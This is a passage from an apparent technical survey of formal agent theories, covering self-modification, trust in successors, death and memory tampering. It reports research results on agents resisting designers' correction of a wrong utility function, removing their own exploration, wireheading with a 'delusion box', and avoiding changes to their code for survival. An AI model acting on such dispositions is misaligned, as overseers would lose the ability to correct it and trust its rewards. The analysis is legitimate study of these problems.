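The theory's largest gap is its lack of learning results comparable to the convergence theorems for AIXI and the reflective agents. Kosoy told Filan in the interview that the 2021 work proved no bounds on a physicalist agent's loss, but expected that simple ones could be proved. For example, if an agent can find out which universe it is in by an experiment without incurring any loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025, Ogren still called the lack of a learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies learning with imprecise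 beliefs, including models that predict the result of only one recommended action in each state. But its agents have separate actions and observations, so its results do not carry over directly.

Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. It does not cover learning about the physical world in general, because a single wrong move may do permanent harm. Instead, the agent learns facts about computation by running experiments on a simulator, then gives a finished program to a controller that acts in the world. The definition leaves out the experiments' side effects, which makes learning easier to define but sets aside the problem that Soares's thermometer game illustrates. The proposal defines successful learning but does not include an agent that achieves it.

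Other parts of the theory are also provisional. The original definitions cover only finite sets of programs and physical states and a fixed time limit. Kosoy and Appel did not define a simplicity prior for their hypotheses, although Kosoy thinks it would not be hard. They also did not know how to define the loss of an agent that wants diamonds if the physics used to define a diamond involves chance. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions the transform, because the functions $s$ can rearrange whole computational universes without regard to the separate programs inside them. Ogren would like a list of properties that only one transform can satisfy, which would show whether either version is right.

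The difficult mathematics makes these doubts harder to settle. Filan told Kosoy that it led many people to put off reading the original posts, and some readers interested in the same problems have said they cannot judge the theory. Kosoy supplied ideas for both the quantum paper and Ogren's version, so neither is an independent check. A reader can check the one-program case by hand, but few people outside this small group have worked through the general theorems.

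## Where the theories part on self-modification and death

Suppose somebody offers an agent a reward of 1 if it turns itself into a program that never earns anything again. The offer comes once. If the agent refuses, it earns 0.5 in this step and in every later step. It discounts the future at 0.9, so each step counts nine tenths as much as the step before. Refusing is worth

$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 0.5 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} = 5$$

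Accepting is worth 1, so the agent should refuse. But an agent that assumes it will still choose the best actions after accepting expects to get the 5 from the next step on. It values accepting at $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so it accepts and gets only 1.

The mistake changes the agent's decision across a wide range of rewards, not just in close calls. If the agent earns $r$ per step instead of 0.5, refusing is worth $10r$. An agent that foresees its own ruin accepts only if $r$ is below 0.1, while one that overlooks it compares $1 + 9r$ with $10r$ and accepts whenever $r$ is below 1.

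Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, called an offer of this kind the Simpleton Gambit. Their agents were modelled on AIXI and could rewrite their own code, which the environment could read but not change. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and discussed whether each would modify itself to its own detriment. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version in which the reward is larger than anything the agent could get otherwise, so an agent that maximizes utility is right to accept. The offer of 1 against 5 is a clearer test of planning, because an agent would accept it only through a planning error.

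### When an agent keeps its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a later self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a theorem and identifies cases where the argument fails.

In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the policy or the utility function that the agent will have in the next step. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent is evaluating and $\pi'$ the policy that action $a$ installs. Two ways of valuing the action after a history $h$ are

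$$Q_{\text{ignorant}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big], \qquad Q_{\text{realistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the next percept, $u$ is the agent's present utility function and $\gamma$ is the discount. The formulas differ only in the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. With the numbers above, the offer is worth 5.5 under the ignorant formula and 1 under the realistic one.

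A third kind of agent, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, judges each future by the utility function it will have at the time. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because, at a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest possible value, however badly it plays. A realistic agent refuses because its later self would win fewer games, and it still judges that future by games won.

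Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts depend only on the part of an action that affects the world. An ignorant agent is then indifferent between modifications, so it may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy installs only policies whose choices are equally good by its original utility function. At each step of the proof, if a new policy would choose badly after some percept, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, because the model gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore does not install it.

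Hibbard proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, since it shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. They admit that good performance by realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because the realistic formula measures exactly the performance they want.

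The theorem assumes that percepts do not depend on modifications, so it does not apply to the offer of 1 against 5, where the reward depends on the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss such offers. The realistic formula still gives the right answer if percepts may depend on modifications, but the agent no longer always protects its program. If it earned only 0.05 per step, refusing would be worth 0.5, and it would accept the rewrite for the reward of 1.

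Realistic planning also has drawbacks. If the designers chose the wrong utility function, the agent resists their attempts to correct the mistake. It may also remove its own habit of exploring, because random actions usually lower expected utility. Thompson sampling and Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI both rely on such exploration.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification does. That assumption is reasonable for a program that does nothing useful, but a capable successor is harder to judge. If an agent could foresee every choice its successor would make, it would gain little by building one. An agent with reason to build a successor therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

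Fallenstein and Soares examined an agent's trust in its later versions, using a simplified form of Orseau and Ring's theory. Unlike AIXI, an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework has to establish that its later versions will behave well, but it can use the same method to compare a radical redesign with no change at all. The simplified model also includes a probability that the boundary between agent and world breaks down, so that the next step no longer consists of an observation and an action.

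Their agent has a default action $d(o)$ for every observation $o$. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust can suggest another action $a$, but it has to supply a proof that

$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, d(o))$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. If the proof system is sound, the agent does at least as well as its default, however unreliable the suggestions are.

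Now suppose the suggestion is to become a successor with the same design. The agent needs to prove two things. One is that always following the successor's default would be at least as good as its own present default, which is a fact about the world. The other is that the successor will do at least as well as its own default. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof that this is no worse, so the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true:

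$$\text{Provable}(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi$$

If an agent and its successor use the same proof system, Löb's theorem limits how far the agent can trust the successor's proofs. The system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove. A system that accepted this conditional for every claim of the form "this action is at least as good as the default" would therefore prove every such claim. It would conclude that the default is the worst possible action and approve any suggestion. If it also accepted the conditional for "0 = 1", it would be inconsistent. An agent that uses standard set theory avoids this, but it cannot show that a successor just like itself is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

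A little extra trust can do harm, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is safe, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses standard set theory from completing this argument, so that agent falls back on its default and presses the button.

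The paradox doesn't depend on formal proof, only on an agent's trust in its own later reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that it has almost the same paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions:

- **A descending series of proof systems.** System 7 assumes that whatever system 6 proves is true, system 6 assumes the same about system 5, and so on down to ordinary set theory. An agent that starts with system 7 can approve a successor with system 6, but after seven rewrites it has nothing weaker to move to.
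- **An ascending series.** Fallenstein found an endless series of sound systems in which each can vouch for the next, provided that the statement says some checkable property holds at every time. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$", for every $t$, is a statement of this kind. An agent can justify rewrites without end in this way.

The ascending series can also handle comparisons of discounted utility. At any cut-off time, the remaining steps can add at most their total weight, so an inequality between two infinite sums becomes a sequence of finite checks. The statement "the button will get pressed eventually" lacks the required form because no check up to a given time can refute it. Fallenstein and Soares still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

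The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. By default, it carries on as the same kind of machine. It cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine might approve any action, including the best one by luck. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

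### The offer in each theory

None of the original papers on the rival theories discusses the offer of 1 against 5, but their definitions usually determine what the agent does.

AIXI has no action that changes its own program, so its hypotheses have to describe the rewrite as an event in the environment. Under one hypothesis, the environment still gives a reward of 0.5 for each useful action after the rewrite, and AIXI expects to take those actions, so it expects a total of 5.5 and accepts. Under the other, the environment ignores AIXI's outputs after the rewrite and gives no more reward, so AIXI expects a total of 1 and refuses. Both hypotheses fit a history in which AIXI has never accepted such an offer. The hypothesis in which actions keep working is probably shorter, so AIXI may well accept unless it has evidence of what happens to machines that accept.

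Reflective AIXI has the same two ways of describing the offer, but it has better grounds to trust a successor. Its hypotheses include other reflective AIXIs, so it can estimate the probabilities of such a successor's actions directly, without a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. It therefore avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, provided that both agents use the same oracle.

Self-AIXI predicts its later actions instead of planning them, so it can predict its own ruin. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to being useless after the rewrite. The offer is then worth

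$$1 + 0.9 \times 5(1-q) = 5.5 - 4.5q$$

and the agent refuses if $q$ is above 1/9. It does not need to be sure of the danger. But an agent that has never accepted such an offer has learned nothing directly about what it would do afterwards, so $q$ depends largely on its prior.

Meulemans and colleagues expressly leave out agents that change their own policy or whose environment changes it, and they list safe self-modification among the open problems. Their definitions nevertheless allow a calculation. Suppose an agent with a single model of its actions and percepts correctly predicts that it will take useless actions after accepting, although the world would still pay 0.5 for useful ones. An agent that plans only its present action relies on this prediction and values the offer at 1. An agent that plans $k$ actions, counting acceptance as the first, assumes that it will take $k-1$ useful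 actions before the prediction applies:

$$1 + 0.5\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^{k-1}) = 1 + 4.5\,(1 - 0.9^{k-1})$$

| Actions planned ahead | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 | Refuse |
| 10 | 3.76 | 5 | Refuse |
| 21 | 4.95 | 5 | Refuse |
| 22 | 5.01 | 5 | Accept |
| No limit | 5.50 | 5 | Accept |

More planning makes the agent choose worse here, because it plans actions that the ruined program will not take. Its model may assign those actions almost no probability, but the embedded best response conditions on each action it considers, regardless of how likely the agent is to take it. The result does not contradict the convergence theorems, which assume that one rule keeps choosing the agent's actions. But it does show that to judge a rewrite, an agent must both predict its own actions and use those predictions when it plans.

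In space-time embedded intelligence, a program's value depends on what happens when the world runs it. If utility is the reward at each step, with the same discount, a program that refuses ranks above one that accepts. If a program builds a successor, the effects of the successor's actions also count toward the original program's value. The equation therefore ranks programs correctly without any account of trust, but the program still needs a way to decide. If it decides by proof, it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

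Logical induction alone cannot determine whether to accept the offer, because it has no rule for choosing actions. It could estimate what a successor will do, but a logical inductor's trust in its own later prices does not extend to a different program. Bounded inductive rationality has such a rule, but its agent aims only for the current round's reward. If a hypothesis that recommends accepting promises 1 and has the wealth to back its bid, it outbids one that recommends refusing and promises 0.5, and the agent accepts. The theory's guarantees do not protect the agent here, because they concern averages over endless rounds in which the same agent keeps choosing.

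A selfish physicalist agent also refuses the rewrite, but for a different reason from the realistic agent. It counts a history as its own only while the world runs its program. After the rewrite the world runs a different program, so the agent considers its life over and gives everything afterwards the worst possible value. If the reward of 1 arrives before the rewrite takes effect, accepting is worth 1 and refusing is worth 5. If the rewrite comes first, the agent loses the 1 as well.

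The difference appears when the successor is an improvement, such as a program that would earn 0.9 per step. A realistic planner values acceptance at $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ and accepts. The selfish physicalist still values it at 1, because the later rewards go to somebody else. A faster program that computes exactly the same actions should count as the same agent, since the world would still reflect what the original program does, but an improved program that chooses different actions should not. An unselfish physicalist does not object to such a change, because its loss depends on which computations the world runs, regardless of which program causes them.

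### Death as missing probability

A program that earns nothing still receives percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the event that no further percept arrives. AIXI can represent this because its hypotheses include programs that get stuck, which leave some probability unassigned. If an environment $\nu$ gives the possible next percepts a total probability below 1, the missing part

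$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

is the probability that the agent dies after taking action $a$.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent treats the end of its percepts exactly like entering a state that it can never leave and where its reward is always 0. A future without percepts has value 0 because it has no rewards to add up, not because a designer chose that number, so the value stays 0 whatever scale the other rewards use.

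As a result, shifting the reward scale can reverse the agent's attitude to death. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't affect the agent's choices, because every future loses the same amount. But a future cut short by death contains fewer rewards, so it loses less. The table applies this to two versions of the offer, one in which the agent lives on at the lowest reward and one in which it dies as soon as it collects its payment.

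| Choice | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5 | −5 |
| Accept and receive the lowest reward from then on | 1 | −9 |
| Accept and die | 1 | 0 |

Refusing is worth 4 more than a useless life on both scales. Death is no better than a useless life on the first scale but is the best option on the second. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

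They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety measure, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own. AIXI itself has no settled attitude to death. Designers can remove the dependence on scale by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward, but their choice then determines the agent's attitude.

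AIXI also has to estimate how likely death is, and survival biases its estimate downward. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of dying at each step in a risky environment, while a safe environment produces the same percepts in the same proportions. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. The odds fall to about 12 percent of their starting value after 20 steps and about half a percent after 50. The agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, but the agent cannot learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero along the path it follows, even if the risk is real.

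AIXI can keep believing in a danger that it always avoids. An agent that stays safely at the top of a cliff, for example, gets no evidence about whether jumping would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever but not necessarily that it is immortal.

This reading of missing probability also applies to joint AIXI, although no source makes the connection. In the copying world, for some sequences of actions, the sum of joint AIXI's estimates of the risk of death grows without limit over time, even though that world cannot kill it. Reflective AIXI has no missing probability because its oracle assigns all the probability to percepts, so designers who want the agent to consider death have to describe death as a state with its own reward.

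### Death for physicalist and space-time-embedded agents

For the selfish agent in Kosoy and Appel's original theory, death is the worst outcome whatever scale is used for rewards, because lowering every reward by 1 also lowers the value of death. If there is only one copy of the agent, the last row of the table becomes 1 and −9, the same as for a useless life. This agent would therefore choose a life with a reward of −0.99 per step over death, whereas Martin and colleagues' agent would choose death over any life with negative rewards.

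Kosoy and Appel's verdict is more stable, but it rules out preferring death to endless suffering, as many people do. AIXI can represent that preference with an explicit death state. The original physicalist theory cannot represent it for a selfish agent that is sure death is the end, because of the monotonicity principle. Ogren's revision leaves the value of death open. Because no agent observes its own death, AIXI grows confident that it will not die, whereas Kosoy and Appel suggested allowing for experiences after death.

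In Orseau and Ring's theory, death matters only through the utility function. The world keeps producing new bits after the agent's program stops working, and the utility function still evaluates them. In the Game of Life example, a program that turns itself into an inert wall around the heart loses no utility when it stops computing, as long as the wall holds. Subtracting a constant from the utility of every step doesn't change the ranking of programs, because no history ends early.

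Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a survival agent whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that an ordinary reward-seeking agent can end up behaving like one. If it finds a "delusion box", a mechanism that lets it alter its own observations, including its reward, it can set its reward to 1 forever. It starts to use the box at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its expected reward without the box. For $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two thirds.

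Once the agent can give itself the maximum reward, the only remaining threat is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case with two possible programs, the original agent and a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The best reward-seeking agent that knows its environment then behaves exactly like the best survival agent. Control over its reward can therefore lead an agent to avoid death even if its utility function doesn't mention survival. Their knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has no lasting use for the delusion box, because it learns little from observations it programs itself, but the threat of death does make it more cautious.

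The survival agent may stop exploring altogether. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it does not find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

Exploring more carries the opposite risk, and asymptotic optimality, the usual standard for learning agents, does not penalize it. An agent meets this standard if its policy eventually becomes as good as any other from the situation it is in. Meulemans and colleagues note that the random exploration that achieves this can leave an agent unable to affect the world. Every policy is then equally good, so the crippled agent still meets the standard.

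## Where the theories part on memory that may have been altered

An agent's memory can change while its program stays intact. If someone erased a week from a robot's log, or replaced it with a week that never happened, the robot would reason correctly from a false past. AIXI has no direct way to represent this possibility. Other theories can, but they differ on whether an agent should act on it.

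### Why AIXI cannot question its history

After $t$ cycles, AIXI's weight for an environment $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu \mid h_t) = \frac{w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}$$

AIXI's formula treats the recorded actions and percepts as fixed data. AIXI is uncertain about which environment produced them, but the formula has no term for the chance that they never occurred. Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI also condition on the record, though Reflective AIXI has different hypotheses.

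A false record can do more harm to agents that predict their own actions, although no source draws this conclusion. AIXI treats its recorded actions only as inputs to the environment, whereas Self-AIXI also treats them as evidence about its own policy. If somebody plants a record full of reckless actions, Self-AIXI will come to expect to act recklessly. Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents that use one model for both themselves and the world. These agents may also change their beliefs about the world because of actions they never took.

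AIXI can imitate doubt about its memory to some extent. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate a world in which somebody plants a record. Such a program outputs the planted percepts as if they had arrived in order, then outputs what happens next in that world. If it has enough weight, AIXI makes much the same predictions as an agent that suspects its record was planted.

AIXI cannot plan for its own forgetting. Suppose an agent learns today which of ten codes will earn a reward of 1 tomorrow, but a fault will erase its memory overnight. Writing the code on a wall reduces its reward by 0.1. The agent should write it down, because it then gets 0.9, whereas guessing tomorrow would get it only 0.1 on average. But AIXI's formula calculates every later maximum as if the agent still had its full history. Even if AIXI knows its environment perfectly, it therefore expects 1 if it leaves the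 wall blank and 0.9 if it writes, so it doesn't write the code down.

### An agent that can doubt

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.01 chance that somebody tampered with its memory overnight. In the morning it finds a record saying that a certain door leads to a reward of 1. An honest record would have exactly this content with probability 0.001, while a tamperer would write it with probability 0.5. By Bayes's rule, the probability of tampering is

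$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.005}{0.00599} \approx 0.83$$

Opening the door gives a reward of 1 if the record is genuine and nothing if somebody planted it. Staying put gives 0.4 for certain. An agent that allows for tampering values opening the door at about 0.17, so it stays. An agent that takes the record at face value expects a reward of 1 and opens the door.

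The agent's suspicion depends on what the record contains. If a tamperer and an honest process were equally likely to produce this record, the probability of tampering would remain 0.01. Here a tamperer is 500 times as likely to produce it, so the agent should stay if it initially put the probability of tampering above about 0.003.

An example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius offers a reason to take one's memory as given. A coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La through the mountains or by sea. Guards at the gate give anyone who came by sea a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who came through the mountains keeps a true memory, but would have had the same memory after a sea journey. It seems that on arrival this traveller should become only half sure of having crossed the mountains, even though nobody altered that traveller's memory.

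Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of this example to argue that people do not always have to infer the past from how things now seem. They can retain facts about the past as evidence and start reasoning from them. This supports AIXI's way of reasoning when its memory is true, but AIXI also gives planted records the same authority, which the argument does not support.

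### Forged histories

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), studied agents whose environment can write to their memory but cannot change their code. In each cycle, the environment outputs a complete record of actions and observations, which becomes the agent's entire memory. A record is true if it has grown by one action and one observation per cycle and its earlier contents have never changed. Otherwise it is counterfeit. At first, the agents choose their actions as if every record were true.

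An agent with a deterministic policy can detect some forgeries in its memory by working out what it would have done at each point. If the record shows a different action, the record is forged.

But an environment can pass this test while repeatedly altering the memory. Suppose it lets the record grow unaltered for ten cycles, deletes the last five, changes the final remaining observation, and repeats. After 1,000 cycles, the agent has a record of about 500, and every action in it is one the agent would have taken. The environment has received all 1,000 actions, so it may contain more information about the agent than the agent can detect.

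An agent with a reliable clock could tell that this record is too short. Orseau and Ring therefore ask which agents an environment can still fool if the record must also have the right length.

| Agent | What it seeks | Undetected alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Can continue forever |
| Reward-seeking, such as AIXI | Reward | Can continue forever |
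| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment | Only finitely many |

The first result relies on the agent becoming predictable. One environment always shows 0, and another always shows 1. A prediction-seeking agent soon predicts either one perfectly, and its behaviour becomes computable. A third environment can then write out a complete history of 0s or of 1s, including the actions the agent would have taken. It can switch the agent's memory between the two histories in every cycle, and each history looks genuine.

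The same trick can work on a reward-seeking agent because in some environments the agent stops exploring and settles into a computable routine. Extra exploration may not help if the environment can predict when the agent will explore. Encrypting the memory could help only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory.

The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because no environment can keep predicting its actions. If its actions were predictable, two environments could respond identically to those actions and differently to others. The agent would never tell them apart, which contradicts a theorem that it eventually learns its environment. Orseau and Ring argue for this but do not fully prove it. They note that a forger might be able to turn a true record into a consistent false one by some mechanical change, without predicting the agent.

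### Why forgetting favours random actions

AIXI chooses its actions deterministically, and Orseau and Ring prove that this can be a serious handicap when the environment controls the agent's memory. In their example, the environment restores the agent to the same memory state after the first and second cycles. From the third cycle on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from its second action. Otherwise it gives 0 and restores that memory state again. A deterministic agent always acts the same way in the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a fair coin averages a reward of 0.5.

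However, randomness weakens the test for forgery. An agent that could have taken any action cannot prove a record false from the actions in it. It can still treat an unlikely action as evidence of tampering if it can estimate how likely each record is. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history.

### How likely is a memory?

An agent that knows its memory may be false does not know how many cycles have passed, because the same memory could occur at several times. Orseau and Ring start with an observer that takes no actions. If $q$ is a program for the world, $w_q$ is its weight, and the time weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1, the probability of memory $m$ is

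$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_{t \,:\, q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

where $q_t$ is the memory that the world produces at time $t$. For example, suppose the time weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A world that always produces $m$ gives it a probability of 1, while a world that produces it only at time 3 gives it 1/8. If the two worlds start with equal weights, finding $m$ makes the first eight times as likely as the second. The formula favours early times because equal weights for infinitely many times could not sum to 1.

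Actions make the problem circular. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do next. At that point it will not know what came before, so it will have to consider every past that could have led to its memory, and which pasts could have done so depends on how the agent acts. AIXI avoids this problem because it takes its past as known.

Orseau and Ring break the circle by treating every possible sequence of past actions of the same length as equally likely:

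$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \gamma_t \, \frac{N_{q,t}(m)}{|\mathcal{A}|^t}$$

$|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions, and $N_{q,t}(m)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ that lead world $q$ to produce $m$. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the memory is a string of twenty 1s. A world that prints 1s whatever the agent does produces this memory after all of the roughly one million possible sequences, while a world that copies the agent's actions produces it after one.

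The formula therefore favours the printing world by a factor of about a million, apart from the worlds' starting weights. This factor is reasonable if the agent's past actions were random. But an agent that always chooses 1 would certainly have produced this memory in the copying world, so the factor is wrong for that agent. This objection is not in the paper, but Orseau and Ring suggest there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

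### Which memories count for a physicalist agent

Kosoy and Appel's theory handles false memories through the way it scores policies. The agent's program $G$ has to match a policy only on histories that are real memories. A history $h$ is real if the world actually ran the agent on every earlier part of it and got the recorded action each time:

$$G_{y'}(g) = a \quad \text{for every } y' \in I \text{ and every earlier part } g \text{ that } h \text{ continues with action } a$$

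The bridge transform supplies $I$, the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts, and $G_{y'}(g)$ is the program's action on $g$ in universe $y'$. If the action is the same in every universe in $I$, the world has determined it by running the program. Any results from the agent's computer that appear in the history must also be correct.

If a tamperer starts a copy of the agent with a record of ten steps that the copy never lived through, the record is not a real memory, and the agent's policy is not responsible for what that copy does.

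Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent is responsible for the deceived copy too. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy in advance and follows it on every history, real or false. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents choosing whole policies as a promising direction for decision theory. Kosoy told Filan that the physicalist theory is also updateless in this sense. The two theories differ in which histories the policy counts on.

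The door example, which Kosoy and Appel do not discuss, shows what follows from this difference. Out of 100,000 possible mornings with the probabilities given earlier, the agent finds the record on 99 honest mornings and on 500 mornings after tampering. A selfish physicalist agent does not count experiences that depend on a false memory as its own, so only the honest mornings affect its choice.

| Agent | Mornings that count | Total from opening | Total from staying | Choice |
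|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 599 | 99 | 240 | Stay |
| Selfish physicalist | 99 | 99 | 40 | Open |

The physicalist agent acts as if the record were certainly true. It gets 1 instead of 0.4 on mornings when the record is true, while its deceived copies get nothing.

Kosoy and Appel accept this kind of result because they want an agent that can learn. They argue that learning requires an agent to trust its memory, so no guarantee about learning is possible if the agent must also account for copies of itself with false memories. An updateless agent may ignore true evidence because a deceived copy would have the same evidence. In the example, it gives up more than half of the available reward every morning that its memory is accurate.

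This reason is persuasive if false memories are rare, but less so if the agent has good grounds to expect them, as it does here. Kosoy and Appel call their rule "tentative". Their one result in its favour was that a policy's score does not depend on what it prescribes for histories its own actions could never produce. They hoped later theorems about learning would justify the rule. Kosoy's later proposal for learning keeps a similar restriction by applying the policy only to copies of the learner that are connected to a working simulator.

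The rule also accepts some memories that most people would call false. In Orseau and Ring's example, the environment shortens the record and changes its last observation. The shortened record still counts as real, because the world ran the agent on every earlier part of it. The definition would generally reject a sudden switch from a history of 0s to a history of 1s, because the agent never lived through the earlier 1s. But a forger could make that history count as real by running the agent's program on each part in turn, as a simulation might.

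### Programs that prepare for false memories

In space-time embedded intelligence, the agent's memory is among the bits that the world can rewrite. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or computing device. Their equation needs no rule about which memories to trust, because it ranks programs by their results.

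If $\rho$ contains the probabilities in the door example, a program that stays ranks above one that opens the door, by 240 to 99. This agrees with the updateless choice because the same program runs on both honest and deceived mornings. A program that writes its code on the wall also ranks above one that relies on a memory it will lose. The equation can account for the possibility that somebody alters the wall too.

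These rankings again depend on $\rho$. Orseau and Ring note that their framework lets one ask which worlds most probably generated a given set of bits. This is the same question as how likely a memory is, and they answered it provisionally.

### False theorems and false prices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines the logical induction criterion relative to a stream of theorems from a trusted theory, so the criterion offers no protection against a false theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues also require a good reasoner to avoid getting stuck at a probability of 0 or 1 for statements that have neither a proof nor a disproof. This requirement does not guard against a forged theorem, because a forged theorem appears to have a proof.

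The theories do not discuss forgery, but their definitions imply two different outcomes. Suppose somebody adds the false sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to a stream of theorems of Peano arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot refute this sentence if they are consistent. The sentence is then true in every plausible world, so its price approaches 1 and no later theorem corrects the mistake. The reasoner still meets the criterion, but for the wrong theory, Peano arithmetic plus the false sentence.

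If the axioms refute the false sentence, the stream eventually contains both the sentence and its negation, and no plausible world remains after that day. The criterion then depends only on the finitely many earlier days. No trader can make unlimited gains in that time, so any computable sequence of prices meets the criterion, however absurd.

A designer could reduce the danger by adding "the prover reported this sentence" to the stream instead of the sentence itself. The reasoner could then remain unsure whether the report was true. But to learn how reliable the prover is, the reasoner would need some results from a source it already trusts.

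Corrupted prices do less damage, because changing them on a finite number of days does not violate the criterion. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that exploits the altered prices. They give it false reports about the altered days, which turns it into a trader that exploits the original prices. The two traders' profits can differ only by a limited amount, so if one can make unlimited gains, the other can too.

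The theorem leaves the prices on all other days unchanged, but a real program would calculate later prices from its corrupted records. The algorithm should still recover, because the combined firm of traders can gain only a limited amount on the corrupted days, and the algorithm limits the firm's total gain on all later days. The algorithm's inventors do not give this argument.

But if the corruption never stops, and somebody resets a sentence and its negation every day to prices that add up to less than 1, a trader can buy both and profit forever.

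## Where the theories part on self-location, copies and simulations

An agent with an accurate memory still has to work out which part of the world it is. Suppose it has a complete description of a world that contains two identical robots, one about to enter a red room and the other a green room. The description includes what each robot will see, but it doesn't identify either robot as the agent. AIXI avoids this question because its hypotheses are about its own percepts, but this makes the hypotheses longer. The theories differ on whether avoiding the question is worth the added length, and on whether the number of copies of an agent matters.

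### What a bridge rule costs

Physics describes particles and fields, while a robot's percepts are things like the brightness of camera pixels. A hypothesis that predicts percepts from physics therefore needs a bridge rule as well as physical laws. The rule specifies where the robot is in the world and how the state of its camera translates into pixels. For AIXI, it also specifies how each action changes the robot's motors. If the laws take 500 bits and the bridge rule takes 200, the hypothesis takes 700 bits and starts with a weight of $2^{-700}$.

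Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that physicists must also count the bits needed to specify the observer's location. His extreme example is the string 1 10 11 100 101..., which lists the binary numbers in order. A very short program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete record of our world. But we can't use it to predict anything until we specify where in the string we are, which takes about as many bits as the record itself.

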